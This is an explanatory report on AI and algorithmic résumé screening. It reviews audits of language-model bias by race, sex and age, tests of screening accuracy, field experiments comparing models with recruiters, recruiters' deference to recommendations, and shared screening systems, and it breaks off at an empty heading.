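Whether extra experience really helps depends on the formula. Take a vacancy that asks for SQL (a database language), reporting and patient records. A specialist's résumé mentions the first two. A former nurse's mentions all three, plus four unrelated terms from her earlier career. If each term appears once, the two match scores defined earlier give opposite rankings:

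| Applicant | Keyword overlap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2 / (√3 × √2) = 0.82 |
| Former nurse | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3 / (√3 × √7) = 0.65 |

Suppose a nurse's résumé matches more of a posting's keywords than any other applicant's, but also lists unrelated earlier work. A tool that scores keyword overlap ranks her first, because the unrelated work doesn't affect her score. Cosine similarity compares the whole résumé with the posting, so the same work lowers her score. A tool can therefore penalise a varied career even if it doesn't use dates.

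Screening tools penalize career changers and people without standard job histories when they set a minimum time in a role, require particular titles or degrees, score how common a career path is, or compare whole résumés in a way that counts irrelevant experience against applicants. A tool that checks each requirement against anything the applicant has done avoids all of these penalties, but without dates it can't distinguish a skill someone used last month from one they last used 15 years ago.

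A recruiter can ask an applicant for more information by phone, but may also learn about the short contracts and the change of field. Brännström and colleagues suspect that the recruiter's choice of whom to contact and the client's final decision affect the outcome more than any other step. The tool's design doesn't constrain either decision.

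## Are language models fair and accurate when they screen résumés?

In experiments that change only the name on a résumé, most language models released since 2024 treat Black and white applicants, and men and women, nearly alike, or slightly favour Black applicants and women. They are less dependable at judging qualifications. In the most careful test of accuracy, published in 2026, the best model failed to pick the better candidate in about one in ten closely matched pairs. Researchers have hardly ever run either kind of test on career gaps or military service, so the results apply only indirectly to people with unusual careers.

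### Race and sex, from 2024 to 2026

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe an experiment they first published in 2024. They added names typical of Black or white men or women to 554 résumés, then used three embedding models to rank the résumés by their cosine similarity to real job descriptions. For each model and each of nine occupations, they tested whether one group's names appeared in the top 10% significantly more often than the other's. White names appeared significantly more often in 85.1% of these tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names appeared significantly more often in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%.

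Those percentages are shares of tests, not applicants, so they don't show how large the gaps were. With enough résumés, a test would count as favoring white names even if the difference in selection rates was small. The white names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, because the researchers wanted name frequencies to reflect population shares. Some of the preference may have been for familiar names.

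Gaebler and colleagues got nearly the opposite result from eight chat models in the same year. The models rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interview transcripts, or replaced the Texas school district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia.

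An, Huang and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). All five scored women higher than men, but most scored Black men lower than white men. Relative to white men, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

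Small differences in score matter most near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants would pass. GPT-3.5's bias would raise Black women's chance of passing by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4. Taking 35% as the rate for white men, the ratio between the two groups is:

(35 − 1.4) / (35 + 1.7) = 0.92

That is well above the four-fifths mark, so a standard audit wouldn't flag it. But a difference of 1.4 percentage points amounts to 1,400 people for every 100,000 Black men who apply.

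*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compares the widest range of model generations, with 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers wrote pairs of short profiles that differed only in the name, matched them to about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies, and had each model answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. GPT-3.5 accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, which gives the gap:

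(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The researchers copied, as closely as they could, a field experiment that sent 83,000 applications to Fortune 500 companies. That experiment found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The largest gap came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no measurable gap by race or sex.

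*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports a July 2026 audit in which researchers tried to provoke bias in three current models. They weakened the candidates, loosened the instructions and added the kind of language about "culture fit" that employers use. Differences by race and sex stayed very small throughout. The researchers also confirmed that the models could detect real differences in candidate quality, which makes this result more informative.

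That audit also provides some evidence on age, which researchers test much less often. The models appeared to favour older, more experienced candidates, but most of the effect came from how the researchers had built the résumés, because it is hard to make someone older on paper without also giving them more experience. A modest preference remained when the instructions were casual.

### Why audits of the same model disagree

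It is tempting to conclude that AI companies removed an old bias against Black applicants and women, and in some cases overcorrected. But the only 2023 model in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* is GPT-3.5, and other researchers got different results from it:

| Audit | GPT-3.5's task | By sex | By race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Score real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Favoured women | Favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates over white ones |
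| An and colleagues, in VoxDev | Score invented résumés from 0 to 100 | Favoured women | Scored Black men below white men, but Black women above them |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Answer yes or no to a short profile | Favoured men | Favoured white names |

The 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues, best known for its parental-leave tests, found no detectable bias by race or sex. Some of the disagreement between audits may arise because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, and the rest probably comes from differences in how the audits were designed. The change between model generations is therefore less certain than a single chart of 14 models suggests.

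*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models across 70 professions. Each model received a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. It chose the better-qualified candidate, then chose again with the names swapped. All 22 models chose women more often. But when the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, the average difference between men and women was negligible, and no individual model showed a significant difference.

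These results are consistent if the preference is weak. Suppose a woman's name adds a hundredth of a point to a candidate's score. That hardly changes the average score, but it can decide every choice between two otherwise equal CVs. Which test is more relevant depends on how the employer screens applicants. Scoring candidates separately resembles a system that advances everyone above a cut-off, while forced choices are closer to a ranking, which has to break ties.

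Rozado also found that order and labels, which are unrelated to merit, affected the models' choices. A model unaffected by them would choose each option 50% of the time.

| What differed between the candidates | Chosen more often | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Man's or woman's name | Woman | 56.9% |
| Name plus a line stating gender | Woman | 58.9% |
| Pronouns after one candidate's name | Candidate with pronouns | 53.0% |
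| Labelled "Candidate A" or "Candidate B" | Candidate A | 52.3% |
| Listed first or second | First | 63.5% |

The order in which candidates were listed had about twice as large an effect as their sex, a gap of 27 percentage points compared with 14. If an auditor always listed the man first, a model that favored the first candidate to this degree but was unaffected by sex would choose women only 36.5% of the time. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.57 (36.5% to 63.5%), which looks like severe discrimination. Rozado avoided this mistake by listing each name first once.

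*Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that across 41,717 comparisons, forcing a model to choose produced a ratio of 0.39 that came from format and position, not genuine bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) makes the broader point that such effects of the measuring method are about as large as demographic bias. They can also hurt real applicants, since an employer who pastes résumés into a chatbot in alphabetical order may be favouring people whose surnames begin with A.

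Résumés reveal identity through more than a name. In their salary experiment, Keita and colleagues changed names, titles and pronouns separately from descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They tested four models in two roles, a regular recruiter and a senior HR expert, making eight cases. The masculine wording raised the estimated salary in all eight, by about 1% to 3%, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four. An audit that changed only names would have missed much of the difference. However, the wording gap isn't purely a response to sex, because a phrase like "business leader" also describes a candidate's work.

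Keita's models favoured men, while most recent screening audits found that models favour women, perhaps because the studies asked the models for different things. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked the same models separately whether they would hire a candidate and what they would pay. Women were about 14% more likely to be hired, but most of the models offered them less than men. The pay gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries combined. The experiments come from a 2024 thesis and used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the effect sizes are out of date, but they show that a single model can favour women in hiring and men in pay.

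Bias can also depend on how well the applicant fits the job, so an audit based only on strong candidates can miss it. In the 2026 version of *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster tested identical résumés with and without names on free AI platforms. For a highly qualified finance candidate, adding a name changed the score from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by less than two points on average. For an underqualified applicant to a fraud-prevention job, it lowered the score by 8 to 24 points, whichever race or sex the name suggested.

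In research by Karvonen and Marks (2025), cited by Keita and colleagues, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used one short prompt without such details and turned off step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's newer models, so an employer's system may not show the same small gaps.

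### Do models pick the better candidate?

An unbiased screener is of little use if it can't tell who is qualified. Its accuracy is hard to test because nobody knows how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Comparing a model with human recruiters doesn't solve the problem, since the recruiters may be wrong too.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by building pairs of résumés in which the stronger candidate was known. They collected 186 job postings and used language models to sort each posting's qualifications into required and preferred. They generated a base résumé with all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications to create a weaker candidate, or added preferred ones to create a stronger candidate.

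Suppose a posting requires SQL, Excel and two years of reporting experience, and prefers Python. The base candidate has the first three. The weaker candidate lacks Excel, while the stronger one also knows Python. An employer may not care much about Python, but on the posting's own terms it can't make the candidate worse. The measure of accuracy is:

accuracy = pairs in which the model picks the better candidate / all pairs with a better candidate

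Models could also decline to choose, which counts as an error here. The table shows five of the nine models. The ranges cover résumés generated by Claude and Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |
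| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |

The close pairs matter most, because when hundreds of people apply for a job, many of those near the cut-off will have similar qualifications. The smaller Llama 3.1 model made fewer errors on these pairs than the larger one, but the two models made different kinds of errors. About 94% of the larger model's errors were refusals to choose, compared with 35% of the smaller one's. If those shares hold for close pairs, the larger model picked the worse candidate about 3% of the time and the smaller one about 22%.

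A model's refusal to choose between two candidates does much less harm if a person then compares them. But a ranked list has to put one of them first, so a system that can't separate them by their qualifications will order them by something else.

Castleman and colleagues also made pairs of equally qualified candidates, with different wording and different signals of race and sex. The right response was to decline to choose. For software-engineering jobs, GPT-5 did so 98% of the time, GPT-4o mini 72% and Llama 3.1 8B 18%. Some models' explanations cited differences that didn't exist, such as "better formatting". When the researchers required a choice, models tended to select white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

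Language models judge invented résumés more accurately than real ones. On anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average. GPT-5 dropped from 94% to 87% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 97% to 92%. AI companies have since replaced both models, and newer and larger models were generally more accurate in this test, so the best current ones probably do better. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) extended the method to candidates who differ in several required qualifications at once.

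The test covers only the simplest screening decisions, in which one candidate has every qualification the other has and more. Real applicants usually have different strengths. For example, a former nurse may know patient records while a conventional analyst has more experience with SQL. Neither has all the other's qualifications, so the test can't show which of them a model should choose.

### Equal treatment can hide poor judgement

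A program that gave every applicant 90 points would have no gap by race, sex or age, but it wouldn't help an employer choose between them. Webster found something close to this in mid-2025, when the free version of Grok 3 gave a human-resources résumé and a finance résumé the same average scores whichever of six race and sex groups the name suggested. By that measure, it was the fairest of the 13 model versions tested.

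Webster then removed the names and had each model assess the résumés for jobs they didn't fit. For a human-resources manager's job, the two models gave these scores out of 100:

| Résumé | GPT-4o, free version | Grok 3, free version |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Fraud and call centres | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

Grok hardly distinguished between the three. It did give a well-written service-industry résumé only 15 points for a director of finance job, but when Webster filled a service-industry résumé with misused financial terms, including a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital, the score rose to 92. With the slower version of LeChat, from the French company Mistral, the score rose from 10 to 89.5. GPT-4o gave both résumés low scores and described the second as a satirical or incoherent imitation of finance experience.

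This audit was small, with three main résumés and three attempts at most tasks, and the versions it tested are now old. Webster did the work independently but later became a contractor for Microsoft, which owns one of the eight platforms. Even so, the differences between models are far too large to be due to chance. An employer who compared the models only on demographic gaps could have picked one of the worst.

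Group averages can also hide unfairness to individuals. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two names in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%. The published gap implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one, so most of the differences cancelled out, leaving a net gap of only three percentage points. A ratio of selection rates would therefore barely reflect how often the name decided who got the interview.

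In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés that were identical except for the name. The facts stayed largely the same, but the sentence on how well the applicant fitted the job varied with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When another language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, these differences changed some outcomes without consistently favouring any group. Standard audits would probably miss the problem, even though some people would lose an interview because of their name.

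A model can give the same résumé different scores. When Webster repeatedly submitted one nameless résumé for the fraud-prevention job to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score typically varied by about 30% of the average. An applicant near the cut-off could pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

### Commercial products and employers' settings

Most of these audits tested general-purpose models with instructions written by researchers. Outsiders can rarely test the products that employers buy, so some of the most detailed evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest.

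*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) is a study by four employees of Eightfold, which sells hiring software. They compared Eightfold's Match Score, a learned ranking model, with nine language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 0.50. Match Score reached 0.85 and the best language models 0.77. Match Score's lowest adverse impact ratio by race was 0.957, compared with 0.809 or less for the language models.

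Using real applicants is a strength, but "successful" meant that an employer had advanced the candidate to a late stage, such as an on-site interview or a job offer. Match Score had trained on earlier hiring data, which gave it an advantage in predicting employers' decisions, whether or not those decisions were good. If recruiters saw its scores at the time, the scores may have helped produce the outcomes that Match Score then predicted.

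The fairness comparison is also harder to interpret than a name-swapping test. Eightfold's software removed names before scoring, and each group consisted of different people, so the ratios partly reflect differences in work history. GPT-4o selected Asian applicants most often and Native American applicants least often, with white applicants in between, so its lowest ratio didn't come from a preference for white applicants. Webster cites another favourable study of a commercial platform, which covered about 400,000 candidates and was also written by people affiliated with the platform.

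Independent audits of products would help, but they would still need to cover the settings each employer chooses.

Of the race and sex audits described here, only the study by Veldanda and colleagues, which tested parental leave, systematically varied career gaps, and none varied military service. Adding a gap to a test résumé would be easier than deciding how the model should treat it. An auditor knows that a name shouldn't affect the result, but two years away from work might matter for a job that depends on current tax rules and not for one that doesn't. Castleman's method requires classifying every attribute as relevant or irrelevant, and research on how people with gaps perform once hired hasn't established which a gap is. The employer would have to specify how recent the experience needs to be before anyone could judge whether its screener treats a returning parent correctly.

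## Does algorithmic screening pick different people from human recruiters?

At the few companies where researchers have been able to compare them, learned ranking models selected different applicants than recruiters did, and more of the models' choices went on to get job offers. Whether people with unusual backgrounds gained depended on the company and on how the developers built the model. These comparisons use real applicants, unlike the laboratory audits of language models, so researchers can follow people after selection.

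### A coin flip for 800 software engineers

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment that is the closest thing to a direct test of résumé screening. A large company trained a model on four years of applications for software-engineering jobs to predict who would get an offer. For about a year, the model then scored the roughly 40,000 people who applied for these jobs at one location. It gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer.

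The company randomly chose about half of those 800 applications for an automatic interview and sent the rest to the recruiters as usual. It hid the experiment from recruiters and interviewers, so interviewers couldn't mark candidates down because the model had chosen them.

Recruiters interviewed about half of the tails group without any prompting. Heads raised the interview rate by 30 percentage points, and those extra interviewees are the people the model liked and the recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill isolates their results by comparing the two groups:

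offer rate of the extra interviewees = (share with offers after heads − share with offers after tails) / (share interviewed after heads − share interviewed after tails)

If each group had 400 people, the heads group had about 120 extra interviews. Of the extra interviewees, 37% passed, so about 44 people whom recruiters would have rejected got an offer. Recruiters most often rejected such people for a lack of qualifications.

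These extra interviewees were 14% more likely to pass the interview than applicants whom both the model and the recruiters chose, and they were also more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, enough to move an average programmer to between the 58th and 66th percentile. Cowgill measured productivity by lines of code added and deleted. That is a crude measure, although colleagues reviewed all the code and the company didn't reward volume.

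The model also chose more people with unusual backgrounds, and Cowgill attributes the gains to these candidates. They included women, racial minorities, graduates of non-elite colleges, and people with no referral, no previous job or atypical credentials. Interviewers rated the model's choices higher for leadership and cultural fit, but not for general aptitude.

That finding needs some caution because the 2020 draft is unfinished. The section on how results differed between kinds of applicants has a heading but no text, and the advantage in accepting offers is 18% in one place and about 15% in another. Cowgill's CV (2023) still lists the study as a working paper. The study's random assignment is a strength, but nobody can yet check the claim about unusual candidates against published tables.

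Cowgill also warns against judging a model by its weights, the amounts it adds or subtracts for each trait. A model can subtract points for a trait and still help people who have it, if recruiters penalize the trait more. Suppose recruiters interview 10% of applicants without a career gap and 2% of those with one, while a model would interview 10% and 5%. The model would have a negative weight for gaps, but switching to it would more than double the interview chances of applicants who have them. In the experiment, a trait's weight often had the opposite sign from the model's actual effect on applicants with that trait.

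*Your resume is your gatekeeper*, another field study of résumé screening, found that when recruiters did the screening, women were 69% less likely than equally qualified men to get an interview for a gender-neutral job (Pisanelli, 2022). Automated screening reduced that gap by 43 percentage points, to 26. *Computer says 'no'* describes the tool as a simple language model (Lippens, 2024). The original gap is far larger than the differences between men and women in the American callback experiments, so these recruiters may have been unusually biased and unusually easy to improve on.

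### Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done

Most employers can't make Cowgill's comparison from their existing records, because they have results only for the people they selected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, such as a job offer or a good performance review. Without labels for a rejected group, such as people with career gaps, a model can't learn that they would have done well.

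Developers often fill in the missing outcomes in ways that build the recruiters' judgement into the model. Some train it to predict whom recruiters interviewed, and others record everyone the recruiters rejected as a failure. Training only on people who had interviews avoids both mistakes, but it leaves little data for making predictions about the kinds of applicant recruiters rarely interviewed.

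The few applicants from a group who did get interviews can also mislead the model. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, give the example of a model that would select 50 theatre graduates for interview when recruiters interviewed only five. If those five had strengths that the data don't record, the model will overestimate the other 45. The same could happen with returning parents if the only ones interviewed had a former colleague to vouch for them.

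### How an exploration bonus works

A standard model ranks people by their predicted chance of success. Li and her co-authors tested a different approach, which also gives credit for uncertainty. Their model adds an exploration bonus for applicants who differ from the people in its training data, because interviewing them teaches the employer more:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus

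bonus = √((x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

x is a list of numbers describing the applicant's traits, x̄ is the average of those numbers in the training data, and V measures how much the traits vary there. The bonus is large when an applicant is far from the average on a trait that hardly varies. With a single yes-or-no trait, such as having a career gap, the formula reduces to the applicant's distance from the average divided by the square root of V, where V is the sum of everyone's squared distances.

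Suppose an employer has interviewed 900 people without a gap and hired 12% of them, and has interviewed 100 people with a gap and hired 8%. Counting a gap as 1 and no gap as 0, the average is 0.1, and V is:

900 × 0.1² + 100 × 0.9² = 90

The bonus is 0.9 / √90 = 0.095 for someone with a gap and 0.1 / √90 = 0.011 for someone without one. The first two rows of the table show the resulting scores. The remaining rows show what happens after the employer interviews another 400 people with gaps, depending on how well those people do.

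| People interviewed so far | Predicted chance | 1.96 × bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first: 900 without a gap | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| At first: 100 with a gap | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Later: 900 without a gap | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Later: 500 with a gap, 8% hired | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Later: 500 with a gap, 14% hired | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

A standard model would keep ranking people without gaps first, because it would never get the evidence to change its estimate. The exploration model starts by ranking people with gaps first. If they still do worse after 500 interviews, the bonus has shrunk enough that people without gaps rank first again. If they do better, the employer has found good workers it would have missed under its old ranking.

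In the first case, exploring leads to 32 hires from 400 interviews, whereas interviewing 400 people without gaps would have led to about 48. The bonus is also large here, because an ordinary 95% confidence interval for 8 hires out of 100 has an upper limit of about 15%.

An exploration bonus moves unfamiliar applicants up the list because little is known about them. Developers usually do nearly the opposite for rare career paths, pulling the estimate for a small group towards the average.

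### What the bonus changed at a Fortune 500 company

Li and her co-authors applied both kinds of model to 88,666 real applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters had rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone. The researchers trained the models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used them to choose among people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. Each model picked as many people as the recruiters had.

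| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Women's share | Share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models did far better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The standard model selected less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did, while the exploration model selected more than twice as many as the recruiters.

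The researchers tested the models on old records, not in a live trial, so the models' hiring rates are estimates. If a model chose someone who was never interviewed, the researchers inferred the result from similar people who were. This inference would be misleading if the recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data didn't record.

The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others, so the researchers could test whether recruiters recognised hidden quality. If they did, the strict ones should have ended up with better interviewees, but they didn't. Among interviewed applicants, the recruiters' preferences also had almost no relation to who got hired.

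Being hired still reflects the company's own judgement of quality, and few records covered job performance. Among 180 hires with performance ratings, the kind of applicant that recruiters favoured was less likely to earn the top rating. Both models' scores were weakly and positively correlated with top ratings, but this group was small and highly selected.

Such a bonus can help someone with an unusual career only if the model records the traits that make it unusual. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from the exploration model, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, so much of the original increase came from treating race as a rare trait. An unusual degree subject or work history can also earn a bonus, as HR Dive noted in its summary of an early draft. But a career gap can't earn one if the software doesn't extract dates.

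The bonus doesn't guarantee anyone a place. In a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, the exploration model detected the improvement much sooner than the standard one. When the researchers simulated a fall in quality instead, the exploration model selected far fewer minority applicants. In the real data, neither model visibly learned over the 16 months, partly because each could learn only from people the recruiters had also interviewed. Li and her co-authors found no reports of employers using this method.

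### When a model copies past bias and when it reduces it

Cowgill argues that whether a model trained on biased decisions repeats the bias depends on how inconsistent those decisions were. An applicant with a career gap may still get an interview because a recruiter who dislikes gaps is in a good mood, or because a more lenient colleague is filling in. Such exceptions act as accidental experiments, and a model can learn from their results.

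Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between an applicant with a gap and one without, and can interview only one of them. Unknown to the recruiter, 60% of the applicants with gaps would pass the interview, compared with 30% of the others. The company records only who received an offer, as in Cowgill's model, and counts everyone else as a failure. After 100 choices, the records look like this:

| Times the recruiter chose the person with a gap | Offers to people with gaps | Offers to people without gaps | Whom the model prefers |
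|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | People without gaps |
| 20 | 12 | 24 | People without gaps |
| 40 | 24 | 18 | People with gaps |

In the middle row, automation makes matters worse. The recruiter at least chose people with gaps 20% of the time, but the model applies the majority preference consistently and never chooses them. In the last row, it reverses the bias. If q is the share of choices that went to people with gaps, and p₁ and p₀ are the pass rates with and without a gap, the model favours people with gaps when:

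q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀

If 60% of people with gaps and 30% of those without would pass, q must be above one-third. If only 35% of people with gaps would pass, q must be above 46%. A little inconsistency is therefore enough to reveal a prejudice against much stronger candidates, but a prejudice against slightly stronger ones can stay hidden in the data unless recruiters choose almost at random.

Decisions made with a strict gap filter are the worst training data for a screening model, because they include no accepted applicants with gaps for it to learn from. Experienced recruiters' decisions can also be poor training data if they are more consistent than novices' decisions but just as biased.

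In the middle row, 12 of the 20 people with gaps passed (60%), compared with 24 of the 80 without (30%). A model with records of who had been interviewed could use those rates to rank people with gaps first. Such records help, but they don't guarantee that a model will choose more people from a disadvantaged group. Li's standard model had them and still chose fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters did.

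Cowgill's argument also requires the exceptions to be unrelated to quality. If recruiters interview people with gaps only when they have outstanding references, those people's results are a poor guide to how others with gaps would do. The argument also fails if the interviewers are badly biased too. In the example, if interviewers wrongly turned down more than half of the people with gaps who deserved to pass, the recorded pass rate for people with gaps would drop below 30%, and no amount of inconsistency at the résumé stage would correct the model.

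High accuracy in predicting past hiring decisions may be a sign that a screening model is biased, so an employer who chooses a model for its accuracy could easily pick the wrong one. A model that copies consistent, biased recruiters will predict their past decisions very accurately, whereas the conditions that let a model reduce bias also make past decisions harder to predict.

### Job tests and AI interviews

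Several of the largest field studies concern stages of hiring other than résumé screening. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied an online test of skills and personality that 15 companies used to fill low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score. The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers separate its effect from general trends. Half of all workers left these jobs within 99 days, but workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

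In a more recent experiment at a recruitment firm, researchers randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI-led interviews raised job offers by 12% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%. Of those offered the choice, 78% picked the AI.

Another experiment, with about 37,000 applicants, chose people for the final round by either AI interview or ordinary résumé screening. The pass rate in that round was 20 percentage points higher for those chosen by AI interview. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on recorded interviews, found that an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in finding work substantially better than recruiters did.

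None of these experiments shows that software is better at judging résumés. If anything, they suggest that a résumé is a poor basis for rejecting people. An early AI interview could help a returning parent or a former sergeant by letting them explain their experience before anyone rejects them. But that depends on the employer offering the interview to everyone, rather than first filtering out applicants with career gaps.

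### What recruiters do with a recommendation

Employers often say that software only advises and a person decides. Cowgill's experiment tested how independent that person is. Excluding applicants who had withdrawn, recruiters agreed to interview 60% of those the model had approved when they didn't know about the approval, and 85% when they did. Knowing therefore changed their decision on 25 of every 40 applicants they would have rejected. Nobody had told them how the model worked or whether it was any good.

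Deferring to the model was sensible in this case. The recruiters' own ratings were somewhat useful for predicting who would pass the interview, but added nothing once Cowgill took the model's score into account. However, the experiment covered only applicants the model had scored highly, so it doesn't show whether recruiters would be as quick to reject someone they liked because of a low score, which is the more worrying possibility for people with unusual careers.

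In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI tools, some of which were biased toward candidates of a particular race. Participants followed the biased recommendations up to 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. TechRepublic calls the participants recruiters in its headline, but Wilson, Sim and colleagues refer to them only as "people", and professionals with a job to fill might behave differently.

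Participants who first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious links between ideas such as race and status, were 13% more likely to select candidates the AI was biased against. That improvement is modest given how closely people otherwise follow the AI, and an employer could do more by fixing the tool.

Better software may weaken human review. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to pay attention as AI improves, so a very good tool can lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one that keeps its users alert. Applicants with unusual careers have the most to lose, because their applications most need a second look.

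Advice can also correct people's biases. Avery and co-authors found that evaluators without AI scores rated women lower than men, and that showing evaluators the scores closed the gap. The AI tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to produce a less diverse result than people did without it.

The recruiters in Hoffman's study could overrule the job test and often did. The researchers counted an exception each time a recruiter hired someone with a lower colour score while a higher-scoring applicant was not hired. On average, recruiters made 22% of the possible exceptions. They may have been more willing to disagree than Cowgill's recruiters because they had interviews as well as résumés to go on.

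Workers left sooner when they were hired by the recruiters who overruled the test most. This suggests that recruiters were not overruling it only when they knew something it had missed. At the companies that measured hourly output, the researchers did not find that these workers produced more. The main weakness is that the data record hires but not offers, so a recruiter whose green-rated applicants all turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test.

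This is evidence against giving recruiters unlimited freedom to ignore a good test, but it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. The study also doesn't identify who benefited. Some exceptions may have gone to people with unusual histories, and others to a recruiter's favourites.

Once recruiters mostly follow the software, their decisions become more consistent, and the accidental exceptions that Cowgill's argument depends on disappear. A company that retrains its model on those decisions will have less and less evidence about the applicants the model ranks low.

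### Caregivers and veterans are missing from the results

The résumé-screening evidence comes from very few employers and mostly from skilled jobs. Cowgill studied software engineers at one location of one company. Every job in *Hiring as Exploration* required a bachelor's degree, and over 60% of applicants had a master's. The models in both studies predate today's language-model screeners, which may choose differently.

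Neither Cowgill nor Li reports results for people who left work to care for family. The nearest evidence is Cowgill's finding about people with atypical credentials or no previous job, but someone who has never worked differs from someone returning after four years at home. Li's main list of inputs includes education, employers, referrals and veteran status, but not time out of work. The same records could therefore show whether either model would have interviewed more veterans than the recruiters did, but Li breaks down the published results only by race, ethnicity and sex.

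## What happens when many employers use the same screening system?

When employers share a screening system, an applicant it misjudges can be turned down for job after job for the same reason. In one vendor's records, more applicants failed the screening everywhere they applied than chance would predict. It is much less clear that sharing a system leaves more people without work, because employers still have the same jobs to fill.

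Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If the decisions are independent, the share of applicants that all ten reject is:

0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098

If ten employers each reject half of their applicants independently, someone who applies to all ten has about a one in a thousand chance of being rejected by every one. If all ten use the same rule, they all reject the same half. Researchers call this reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming of a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Systemic rejection means that every employer an applicant applies to turns them down.

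Real markets fall somewhere between these extremes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed dividing the observed rate of systemic rejection by the rate that independent decisions would produce. Independence gives a ratio of 1, and the identical rule above gives 0.5 / 0.00098, or about 512. They also suspected that sharing components can be enough to make programs reject the same people. In tests on three standard datasets, models that shared training data tended to fail the same individuals. Building on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

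### A better algorithm can make hiring worse

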